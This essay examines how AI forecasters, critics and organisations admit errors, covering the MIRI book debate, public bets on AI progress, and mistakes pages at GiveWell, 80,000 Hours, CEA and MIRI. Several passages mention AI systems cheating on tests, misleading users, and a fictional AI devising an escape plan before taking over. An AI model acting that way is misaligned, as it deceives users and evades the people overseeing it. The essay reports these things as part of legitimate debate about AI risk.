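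Lakatos thought a theory could survive a few failures, since every theory faces "an ocean of counterexamples". According to LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience Overview and Transcript*, which covers a talk he gave in 1973, he held that good theories successfully predict striking new facts, such as the return of Halley's comet. A theory is *degenerating* if its defenders keep adjusting the belt to accommodate contrary evidence and never predict anything new. A reader can therefore let an author keep the core after conceding something in the belt, as *AI 2027* did when it corrected its model and kept its main assumptions about growth. The reader should then ask what the repaired theory predicts that its rivals don't.

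### Was the architecture a crux?

Yudkowsky underestimated neural networks, and in 2023 he conceded part of this. Collier thinks his conclusions should have changed too. She says his old posts described AI systems that people would program by hand, while the 2025 book is about networks that training shapes in ways nobody fully understands. Yet, she writes, "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed".

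Sabien answered this charge after Bouchard repeated it. He said he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky, but as he understood it, the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux". A *crux* is a claim that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it. In Sabien's version of the argument, any AI capable enough to end wars or invent ways of extending life would be extremely hard to make safe, however people built it, because the large majority of possible systems that capable don't care about human beings. He thinks deep learning makes the problem worse because even the builders don't understand what they have made.

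The test requires a list of the claims that support the conclusion. *Contra Collier on IABIED* takes its list from another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, and the first five points contain most of the argument.

| Support for the book's conclusion | What the success of neural networks does to it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI is possible, and someone will eventually build it | Makes it easier to believe |
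| AI minds are alien, and nobody knows how to give them reliable human values | Disputed: networks are opaque, but they learn from human writing |
| Developers can't simply train an AI to be nice | Disputed: openly hostile chatbots are rare, but models still cheat on tests and mislead users |
| Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power | Changes little |
| Humanity gets only one chance to get this right | Depends on whether lessons from today's systems will carry over |

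The claim that neural networks would fall short of AGI isn't on the list, and it would be strange if it were, because it is a reason to worry less about the systems companies are building now. Sabien is right that conceding the error doesn't weaken the book's conclusion.

However, the success of neural networks matters to the argument separately from Yudkowsky's error about them. The second and third supports are about how AI systems get their goals, which depends on how people make them. Collier argues that systems trained on human text take in human values and ways of thinking, and that their misbehaviour so far hasn't been very alien. Sabien replies that the book's online supplement dealt with this before she raised it. Bouchard thinks the whole debate depends on whether deep learning differs from human thought in a way that makes it deadly. MIRI therefore needs an argument about neural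 networks in particular, not just the claim that the architecture never mattered. It has offered one, which readers can judge separately from the old mistake.

Collier also asks why the book spends so long on how neural networks work if the danger doesn't depend on them. The MIRI researcher gives several reasons, including that readers know these systems and that the systems show how little anyone understands about what happens inside an AI. They also disagree about the history. Collier says Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that an AI's values would change suddenly while it was improving itself. The researcher remembers a different argument, that nobody knew how to write down the right values or design a process that would arrive at them.

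The old posts should show which of them is right. If the researcher is right, one premise has stayed the same since 2006, and neural networks arguably strengthen it. If Collier is right, MIRI has replaced one argument for its conclusion with another. That would be legitimate if both arguments had been there all along, but giving one up should still have lowered confidence somewhat, as in the fall from 78% to 64%.

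Sabien thinks the theory has also passed something like Lakatos's test. He points out that MIRI spent years warning of deception, hacking and drives that nobody intended, and that such behaviour has now appeared. This is evidence for MIRI's view over that of people who expected well-behaved machines, but it is much weaker evidence against the many safety researchers who think people can probably fix these problems, because they also predicted them.

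### A critic's concession under the same test

The exchange also led Collier to concede a point of her own. In the first version of her review, she treated an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, as "load-bearing for everything that follows" in the book. The MIRI researcher objected that the book's takeover story was deliberately written so that no intelligence explosion happens until the AI already controls the planet. He thought slow progress would still end in disaster, because people can't practise on an AI strong enough to take over the world until one exists.

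Collier replied in the comments that she had chosen the most extreme wording and now agreed that it was "not accurate". She stood by a weaker claim, that the book needs a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. She pointed to the AI in the story, which devises a workable escape plan in a single night of thinking. Another commenter answered that the AI had the same general abilities as before and was only better at using them.

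Her conclusion weakened in proportion to her premise. She allowed that MIRI's case might be plausible without a sharp break, but she couldn't see how it could be certain. The arithmetic supports her emphasis on certainty. If an argument needs five premises, each must be about 99% likely for the total to reach 95%. If a reader then gives just one of them 80%, the total falls to 77%. Doubts like this can seriously weaken the claim that everyone will die, but would hardly affect the claim that the danger is unacceptably high.

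The published review has also changed. It now refers to "fast takeoff" and no longer includes the phrase about everything that follows. It mentions an earlier version but doesn't list the changes, so readers need the quotations in the MIRI researcher's reply to see how much Collier conceded.

### What the error says about the person

An error that leaves an argument intact can still lower trust in the person who made it. Another commenter replied to Sabien that it was reasonable to adjust for MIRI's poor record of predictions. Sabien thought it would be disingenuous to hold Yudkowsky's wrong guesses against him. He compared them to guesses about the middle of a chess game against Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any human. Nobody can predict its moves, but everyone can be confident that it will win.

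The comparison shows how someone can be unsure of the steps and sure of the result, but it doesn't show that AI danger is such a case. People are confident that Stockfish will win because it has won an enormous number of games, and there is no comparable record for superintelligent AI.

How much the record matters depends on how a reader came to accept the premises. Someone who has examined all of them and been convinced has little reason to care whether Yudkowsky misjudged neural networks. Most people can't do that and partly take his word for it. Suppose such a reader thought each of the four premises the conclusion needs was 80% likely, and the error makes them trust his judgement a little less, so that they lower each to 70%. The error refutes none of the premises, but the probability that all four are true drops from 41% to 24%, nearly as far as if the reader had halved the probability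 of one premise.

Richard Ngo, who debated the dangers of AI with Yudkowsky in 2021, thinks such reasoning can easily go too far. In response to Garfinkel's critique of Yudkowsky's record, Ngo argued that people with groundbreaking ideas nearly always have mixed records, and that most people with clean records have never made big claims. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still take his ideas very seriously. Garfinkel replied that being unusually original is different from giving probabilities that other people should adopt. On that view, the mistake about neural networks is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but a much weaker reason to ignore his arguments.

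### Faults admitted, and points kept

Garfinkel later reviewed his own critique and listed both what he would change and what he still believed, so the two lists are easy to compare. He had concluded that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's risk estimates more weight than those of other established researchers. He had set a series of overconfident predictions by Yudkowsky against two reasons for trusting him, that he had thought about the subject for longest and had developed many of the arguments. But Garfinkel admitted that he had done little to explain how to weigh the two sides, and that his central thesis was "importantly under-supported". The conclusion depended on that weighing, so the admission weakened his case for it. He said he should have either defended the claim properly or offered the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

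He also admitted that he hadn't explained how he chose his examples. He had the impression from reading old documents that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and he had used the first cases that came to mind. When he realised they might not be typical, he called them "cherry-picked" and published them anyway.

This fault weakens the points Garfinkel kept more than he acknowledged. One of them was that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions. A handful of chosen examples can't show that if a critic could compile a similar list for any prominent thinker. Garfinkel raised this objection himself, but he answered it only for the nanotechnology prediction. He argued that this prediction was much more serious than a silly school essay, because Yudkowsky had devoted years of his working life to it and because it closely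 resembles his current warning about AI. That is a good defence of one example, but it doesn't show that the others are typical of Yudkowsky's record.

His remaining points don't depend on the examples and would stand even if Yudkowsky's record turned out to be excellent. He still held that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public, and that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of how likely it is to be true.

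## Asking what prompted the admission: lost bets, undeniable results and changes of mind

Garfinkel chose to list the faults in his critique, and he could have kept quiet about several of them. Someone who loses a public bet has much less choice, because the terms are in writing, the winner expects payment, and refusing would look worse than being wrong. Honest and evasive people both concede in that position, so the concession is weak evidence of candour. An admission the author could easily have avoided is stronger evidence, because evasive people seldom make one.

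To judge what prompted an admission, a reader can ask who raised the error first, how long it had been evident, and whether the audience already knew. Many cases are mixed. In a 2017 comment on Econlib, an economics site, Yudkowsky wrote that he had made two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 "and lost both of them". One was against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol. Nobody had asked him about the bets, and his comment is better evidence of his surprise than other people's memories. But the result of the match had been public for ten months, and he added that superforecasters had been on the same side of the bet.

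### How a bet forces a concession

A good bet settles in advance what people would otherwise argue about afterwards, including who decides the outcome. In January 2023, just after ChatGPT had earned a D on his labour economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan bet $500 against Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "mass hysteria".

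Under the terms, an AI of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A on at least five. Caplan grades the exams and has a reason to be harsh, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out an exam and substitute an earlier one. Barnett paid his $500 in advance.

Three months later, a reader ran the original exam through GPT-4. Caplan gave its answers 73 out of 100, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in his class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he said he had expected a C that year and a B in three years, and admitted that "Base rates have clearly failed me". But he didn't concede the bet, because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck.

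Caplan's position is less stubborn than it sounds. If an AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, independently of the others, it will still miss the target of five out of six about 11% of the time. His figure therefore implies that he already expected AI to get an A on roughly nine exams in ten, so he had given up the belief behind the bet almost six years before he had to pay.

A reader pointed out the error, but Caplan marked the answers himself and published them with his comments. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), he describes using a more recent exam to test two remaining excuses, that the first A was luck or that the exam was in GPT-4's training data. He gave it 74 out of 90, another A. His change of mind is easy to measure because Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, quotes him saying in January that some software was already miraculous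 but "ChatGPT isn't, for now".

Barnett had earlier bet the other way. In 2022, he and another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, offered a bet at even odds that no more than one of several milestones would happen before 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market about the bet, lists the milestones, which included a score above 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam. While the bet was still running, one of the two men wrote there that "my AI timelines were simply too long". He added that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones, and that past trends already pointed to a loss unless progress slowed a lot. He could have waited for the deadline to admit his error, and he explained which part of his reasoning had failed.

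Some bets let one of the bettors decide who won. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet on the size of the world economy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, it is plausible that world output was at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Caplan decides what is plausible, so Karnofsky is relying on him to judge honestly even if it means losing the bet.

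### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their final estimates of the chance that this would happen by the 2025 contest, which were less than 8% for Christiano and more than 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years.

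Christiano and Yudkowsky were betting credibility instead of money. If we treat their probabilities of a gold medal as exactly 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8), or 1 bit, of credit. Without one, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano also wrote that losing might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

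The bet's deadline was unclear because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that year's contest. Traders on the prediction site Manifold had to guess how the two men would rule. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader worried that somebody would admit to being wrong by the letter of the bet but claim to have been right "in spirit".

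Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a comment on that market explaining when he would concede. The AI had to work within the students' time limits and get enough problems fully right to earn gold, and its makers couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one. But he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also said that his first guesses had been much more extreme, and that wanting to be consistent had helped keep his final number low.

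That July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Neither solved the sixth and hardest problem, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. Manifold settled the market as yes on 9 December, and a commenter on Christiano's original post reported that he had confirmed the result.

Christiano could have found excuses not to concede. OpenAI had arranged its own grading, and the public challenge that inspired the bet required open-source software, which OpenAI's experimental model was not. But Yudkowsky had rejected the software requirement in 2021, and Christiano had promised before the contest not to quibble over grading. The result forced Christiano to concede mainly because he had already made it hard for himself to refuse.

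The lost bet revealed less about AI than a gold medal given an 8% chance might suggest, because gold required only a modest improvement on models that people could already use. According to Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest, solved one of the 2025 problems when given four tries and came fairly close on two others.

### Winning a bet and winning the argument

In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet $100 that image generators would soon follow complicated instructions. The best one at the time, DALL-E 2, tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. A commenter called Vitor thought such systems lacked an internal model of the world. In a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he called the problem "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a fully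 intelligent machine.

Alexander and his opponent agreed on five image prompts. Alexander would win if, on 1 June 2025, a model could get every detail of three prompts right in at least one of ten images per prompt. Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports the results.

| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
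| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; Branwen agreed that he had won |

Alexander declared victory after three months, and his readers protested. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, then asked his staff to check the images. They found that the llama had no clear bell on its tail and that the basketball, which was supposed to be red, was closer to orange. Alexander accepted their findings and agreed to wait. His readers had forced that admission, but three years later he republished the failed images and repeated that he had been wrong.

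After the final result, Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet. Alexander had described it as a bet that AI would master "compositionality", the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts, and Marcus denied that AI had done so. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on similar examples. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a scene with five characters, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row.

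Alexander had already reported that GPT-4o failed a harder prompt of his own. Surge AI had also asked how well the bet measured understanding of images. Vitor is in a weaker position than Marcus to make this objection, because he had accepted the five prompts as a test, while Marcus had stayed out of the bet, which he thought was stupid. The two bettors could have avoided the problem by asking someone else to write new prompts on the day. Marcus did forecast that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, which readers can check.

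### Results that everyone can see

Without a bet, commentators can choose when to concede and how to describe what they are conceding. Geoffrey Hinton wrongly expected too much too soon. In 2016 he said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. He also said "It might be 10 years", a hedge that The New Republic quotes and most retellings leave out.

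In May 2025, The New York Times revisited Hinton's prediction, and he replied by email. According to the newspaper's summary, reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2025), he said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His five-year deadline had passed four years earlier. The Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years and that there is still a shortage.

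AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists* presents this as a plain admission, and Hinton did answer a direct question directly. But his explanation doesn't fit his original advice to stop training radiologists. If he was talking only about image analysis, hospitals would still need radiologists for the rest of their work, so the advice made sense only if reading images was nearly the whole job. People did act on the advice, and the radiologist writing in The New Republic knows at least a few who chose other careers because of such predictions. Hinton's reported correction covers the date and scope of the forecast but not the advice.

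François Chollet, an AI researcher, announced the result that challenged his own views. He had designed ARC, a set of puzzles that tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules. The best language models' scores rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

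Chollet didn't say whose intuition had been wrong. He had argued that language models would not reach AGI just by getting bigger, and he treated o3 as a different kind of system. That distinction may be fair, because he had already recommended combining neural networks with a search through many possible programs. Whether he had an error to admit depends on how o3 works. Its score supports him if it uses that kind of combination, but counts against him if it is essentially a language model that has learned to think for longer.

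### Changes of mind that nobody demanded

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had been a prominent critic of GPT-3. In a podcast interview in June 2023, he said it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had thought that machines were hundreds of years from approaching human intelligence. He also said he had been naive about a specific point, because he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. Some readers replied that a language model's output does loop back into it, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next one.

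No bet or deadline forced Hofstadter to say this, and he had something to lose by it, since sceptics had often cited him as an authority. It was less sudden than it looked, though. According to Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher and his former student, he had told a roomful of Google engineers years earlier that he was "terrified".

Hofstadter kept some of his old views. The Decoder (2023) quotes him calling it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know only text as reliable authorities. Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, found that he also stands by his theory of consciousness. Hofstadter told Horgan about an essay from around 1993 called "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether humanity's successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and he now wonders about 2033. The changing dates show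 how far his expectations have moved, though they aren't a forecast with probabilities.

Other people changed their minds because Hofstadter had. The New York Times columnist David Brooks phoned him that July and wrote that he now believed much less fervently in AI's limits than he had a week before. Brooks was candid about this, but his change of mind isn't independent evidence about AI.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed his mind while much of his audience still disagreed. In *On being wrong about AI*, he recalls that he "updated, hard" during the pandemic and that people on his blog ridiculed him for taking GPT-3 seriously. He says he didn't invent reasons why his earlier scepticism "had been right all along". He also took a position at OpenAI, so he benefited from his new view too.

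In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, and found that many people there were worried about AI. He wrote an article for Vox warning that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from helping poor people and animals. In 2026, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

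Matthews says two habits of thought misled him. He had assumed that universities, banks and insurers would be reacting if the danger were real, much as Karnofsky had assumed that experts had good objections. He had also distrusted anything that resembled futurism. He now considers unusual forecasts, but he still doubts that the economy will grow by 30% a year or that AI will soon run robot factories in the desert.

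Nobody was pressing him to revisit an 11-year-old article, but by 2026 his readers knew that AI had become important. He discloses that he now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long supported AI safety research, so his colleagues are unlikely to hold the admission against him. His explanation of what went wrong is more useful than the admission itself.

Matthews may also have overcorrected. He calls the predictions that Cotra and another forecaster made for 2025 "very, very accurate" and says they erred mostly on company revenue, but when Cotra scored her own predictions, she found she had been too high on nearly every benchmark. He also illustrates his 2015 mistake with people he met at a conference who went on to distinguished careers in AI, and attendees whose predictions failed are easier to forget.

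### Sceptics who concede nothing

Some sceptics have watched AI pass one test after another and think they have nothing to retract, and they can be right. Mitchell argued in a 2021 essay that people wrongly treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. A machine may pass a test by memorising similar questions or finding a shortcut that the test's designers missed. It may also do well on tests but be of limited use at work. Hong found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

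These arguments carry more weight from people who made them before the result. If a sceptic said that AI would fail a task *because* it didn't understand the world, and AI then succeeds, the sceptic was wrong about either how much the AI understands or whether the task required understanding. Readers can look up the tasks the sceptic originally chose as examples, see how current models do on them, and then try new tasks of the same kind in case the old ones were in the training data.

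Marcus asked which of his claims was supposed to be wrong, and said his main one, from 2022, was that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations (made-up facts) or reasoning. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied by citing an older article, in which Marcus used GPT-2's mistakes to argue that reasoning is inadequate without a reliable grasp of meaning. The commenter said that AI now handles all of those examples perfectly well.

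Both have a point. Companies now also train models to reason at length before answering, so recent successes don't refute a claim about *pure* scaling. But Marcus chose the GPT-2 examples to illustrate a deeper weakness, and they no longer illustrate it. His test with the three-headed bear used new examples, so it is a better argument than any defence of the old ones.

The same commenter describes a bet Marcus has made on whether AI will produce work such as a Pulitzer-calibre book or a Nobel-calibre discovery by the end of 2027. Marcus thought Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had needed extensive guidance. Whether a result like that could count as such a discovery depends on how much human help the bet's terms allow.

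Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made some claims that are easy to check and others that are not. In a January 2022 interview, he said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun can still argue that text gives AI a poor grasp of the physical world, but he chose the example and said "never". Wright disputes another of his claims, that researchers understand their models too well for large, harmful surprises. He points out that the first signs of several abilities, including writing computer code, appeared without anyone planning them. This is good evidence that researchers don't foresee everything, but weaker evidence that the surprises will be harmful.

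The roboticist Rodney Brooks committed in advance to reviewing his own record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every January since. He predicted that each event would happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime. Because he fixed the schedule, he can't wait for a flattering moment to report his errors, but he can still grade himself generously. He predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later counted large language models as fulfilling that prediction, although they are a form of deep learning.

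Brooks's essays contain claims that the scorecard can't settle. In one on common mistakes in predicting AI, he wrote that having a lot of computer power "does not mean we are close" to programs that can do AI research. He gave no date, so even if AI took over most of that research tomorrow, he could still say that computer power alone had never been a good reason to expect it.

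## Reading mistakes pages and post-mortems by safety organisations and AI companies

Readers can learn something about a person's candour from their admission of error, but an organisation's admission is harder to interpret. Several people usually draft it, and they have to think about lawyers, donors or investors, and colleagues who don't agree that anything went wrong. For example, MIRI (2024) announced in January that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. In the announcement, MIRI thanks six people for their help, and one of them dissents from the decision in a footnote.

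Admitting an error is also easier when the people responsible have left. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and an online forum for the effective altruism movement, now thinks that some of its marketing for a 2016 conference was "dishonest", including fake deadlines and emails sent in the names of people who hadn't checked them. The staff involved no longer work there. Sometimes the law requires an organisation to disclose a failure, and the disclosure is then weak evidence of candour.

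### Six questions

Some organisations keep a mistakes page, and others publish a *post-mortem*, an account of a single failure, its causes and what will change. Before opening either, it helps to look up the organisation's best-known failures in news coverage and write them down, because a long list of small faults can easily look complete. Then ask:

1. Who found the error?
2. How long did the organisation take to publish it?
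3. Do the most harmful errors come first, or at least get the most space?
4. Do the failures you wrote down appear?
5. What did the organisation change, and when?
6. When did somebody last update the page?

For AI companies there is a seventh question, whether the law required the disclosure.

### GiveWell's page

GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, keeps a mistakes page with entries going back to 2006, and other organisations have copied the idea. Sentience Institute, a research group, names GiveWell's page as one of two models for its own. Giving Green, a climate charity evaluator, credits several effective altruism organisations for the idea in *Our Mistakes* (2022).

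GiveWell tells readers what its mistakes page leaves out, mainly missteps that hurt only its own productivity or growth. It tries to include anything that might make donors reconsider. The page covers GiveWell's best-known failure, from December 2007, when its two founders promoted GiveWell in blog comments without adequately disclosing who they were, and in some cases deliberately hid their identities. GiveWell apologised publicly and told its existing donors directly. Its board penalised the founders and released the audio of the meeting.

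GiveWell listed this episode first on an older version of the page. It is now tenth of 11 "major issues" because the entries run roughly from newest to oldest. GiveWell hasn't hidden anything, but someone who reads only the first few entries will miss the episode.

GiveWell's division of its mistakes into major and smaller issues is also debatable. In late 2021 it expected to be raising $1 billion a year by 2025, which it later called "a massive overestimate". It told donors that it was holding money back for lack of good places to spend it, and many still believed this after it stopped being true. It also neglected fundraising. GiveWell lists all this as a smaller issue. The major issues include its use of some donors' email addresses to find new donors through Facebook, which it stopped after 18 days. The bad forecast probably cost the charities more than this did. GiveWell could answer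 that the page is about whether people can trust its work, and that its use of private addresses is more relevant to that.

GiveWell found several of the research errors by challenging its own conclusions with help from outside experts. In one case, which few donors could have caught themselves, it had assumed from trials about 30 years old that only 5% of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would get mosquito nets from other sources. Newer evidence suggested 25% to 50% for young children, which could make the programme 15% to 30% less cost-effective than GiveWell had thought.

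GiveWell can also correct errors quickly. According to a note at the top of *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, a review of past grants, staff found an error in the estimates 12 days after publication and corrected it. GiveWell was slower to update its mistakes page about the fundraising forecast. It corrected the number publicly in mid-2022, but the remedies on the page date from April 2024.

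GiveWell last updated its mistakes page in November 2025 and links to four earlier versions, so anyone can see what it has moved or reworded. In the latest update to one entry, about research it had failed to publish, GiveWell admits that 22 grant pages were still unpublished after three months.

### 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism

80,000 Hours gives career advice and considers AI safety probably the world's most pressing problem. The most important 2019 entry in its *Our mistakes* is about the credit it had claimed for changes in people's careers. Cotra, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, found that it had claimed too much when she asked some of those people what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Several gave it much less credit than it had given itself, and she estimated that it had overstated its effect on the careers it tracked by a factor of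 two. The charity published her finding and tightened its standards.

80,000 Hours' entry for 2020 shows how an organisation can mislead people without making a false claim. A staff member asked some highly engaged readers how much the charity valued careers in AI compared with other work on the long-term future, then asked the staff the same question. The readers' figures were two to five times as high as the staff's. The charity broadened its advice, and in 2022 it added a note that its recent content had, if anything, understated how much priority it gave to AI.

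The length of an entry on this page is a poor guide to how much harm the mistake might have done. One short entry describes an adviser who was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The person they advised published work and later regretted it, because it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technology. This may be the most serious mistake on the page, yet the next entry, on abandoned searches for office space, is about twice as long. The biology entry may be brief for good reasons, such as protecting the person's privacy, but it doesn't mention any change to how advisers work.

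The failure most readers would list first is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. A court later convicted its head, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. 80,000 Hours had presented him as a good example, which it calls "a mistake we deeply regret", and it has changed how it vets stories about people it presents as examples. The scandal was already widely known, so the admission took little candour, but it does identify something the charity itself did wrong.

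CEA's *Mistakes we've made* describes the harm FTX did to customers and reports that a law firm found no evidence that anyone at CEA's parent organisation knew of the fraud. That finding addresses the most serious suspicion, but not whether anyone should have been more careful about Bankman-Fried. The section on FTX names no error by CEA.

| | GiveWell | 80,000 Hours | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the page is organised | Major and smaller issues, mostly newest first | By review period | By project |
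| A very public failure | Covert marketing in 2007, which it calls wrong | Promoting Bankman-Fried, which it calls a mistake | FTX, with no error of its own |
| An error that outsiders raised | Optimistic assumptions about how long mosquito nets last | Overstated effect on careers | Slow payments from its funds |
| Most recent material | November 2025 | Review of 2021–2022 | January 2024 |

CEA is more forthcoming elsewhere. It admits that it publicly promised a detailed review of a troubled 2016 fellowship and never delivered one. It also advises readers to judge its work directly rather than take its word, and mentions a thorough outside criticism from 2022. But the page now opens with a warning that nobody is actively maintaining it, so the lack of entries after January 2024 is no evidence that CEA has made fewer mistakes since then.

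### When a research programme fails

MIRI has admitted to a larger failure than running a project badly. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" on research directions it had begun in 2017, but said it was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, its director Nate Soares wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the part of this research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had aimed to find a new foundation for building AI that people could keep in line with their intentions, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. Some staff left, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because it had no settled plans to show donors.

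MIRI kept most of the research private, so only its own people could know that it was failing, and no outsider could have forced this admission. That makes the statement good evidence of candour, but the secrecy also stops readers from finding out what went wrong. Soares himself wasn't sure whether the team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed.

Why the 2017 programme failed matters because MIRI later used the lack of progress as part of its case for halting AI development. In the January 2024 update, it wrote that not much progress had been made in the field, "including at MIRI", and that it had more hope of governments halting AI development than of researchers solving the problem in time. By that December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless an international government effort suspended frontier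 AI research. The programme's failure supports this warning if the cause was the extreme difficulty of the problem, but it is mostly evidence about MIRI if the cause was poor execution or a bad theory.

One reader made a similar objection in a comment on the January update, arguing that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure didn't show that the situation was hopeless. The admission was also easier for MIRI to make than it would have been for an organisation that had promised donors a solution, because MIRI was already pessimistic about most proposed solutions.

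Duncan Sabien later said that a big research push had produced essentially nothing but was the right bet. His account is hard to match to these documents because he dated the push to 2020 and 2021, while the programme that Soares wrote off began in 2017. Sabien may have meant a later effort or misremembered the years. He added that when people at MIRI give a project a certain chance of success, they seem to be "actually pretty calibrated". Readers could check this if MIRI published its estimates before each project started and the results afterwards.

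A potential donor had asked Sabien for something close to that, including which failures had been reasonable bets and how MIRI had divided its budget among them. Sabien named the theoretical work on agents and the 2025 book as successes, and offered some general lessons. He also said that MIRI wants the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one in full, and that donors who want measurable results should give it less. His answer is honest, but it doesn't let the donor tell which of the failures had been reasonable bets.

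### Open Philanthropy's timelines

People sometimes disagree about whether an organisation ever held the mistaken belief. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted in December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, of relying on bad forecasts. He wrote that before ChatGPT it had expected AGI in about 30 years and put the chance of AI ruining the world below 10%, and that these beliefs had controlled its funding. He asked people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong.

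Some disputed that there was an error to admit. The blogger titotal pointed out that nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive. Barnett noted that Cotra's 2020 report had forecast AI able to speed up economic growth about tenfold, and thought around 2050 was still a reasonable date for that. Yudkowsky had also blamed "Oxford" effective altruists. Toby Ord, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied with a record of eight colleagues' forecasts from 2017. Their medians ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. The philosopher William MacAskill, however, wrote that he thought he had been wrong about timelines.

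Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, answered in a LessWrong copy of the thread, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In 2021 he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. He now gives it a more than 50% chance of arriving by about 2031. He granted that his old forecast might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was, and said Kokotajlo had been more correct in an exchange between them.

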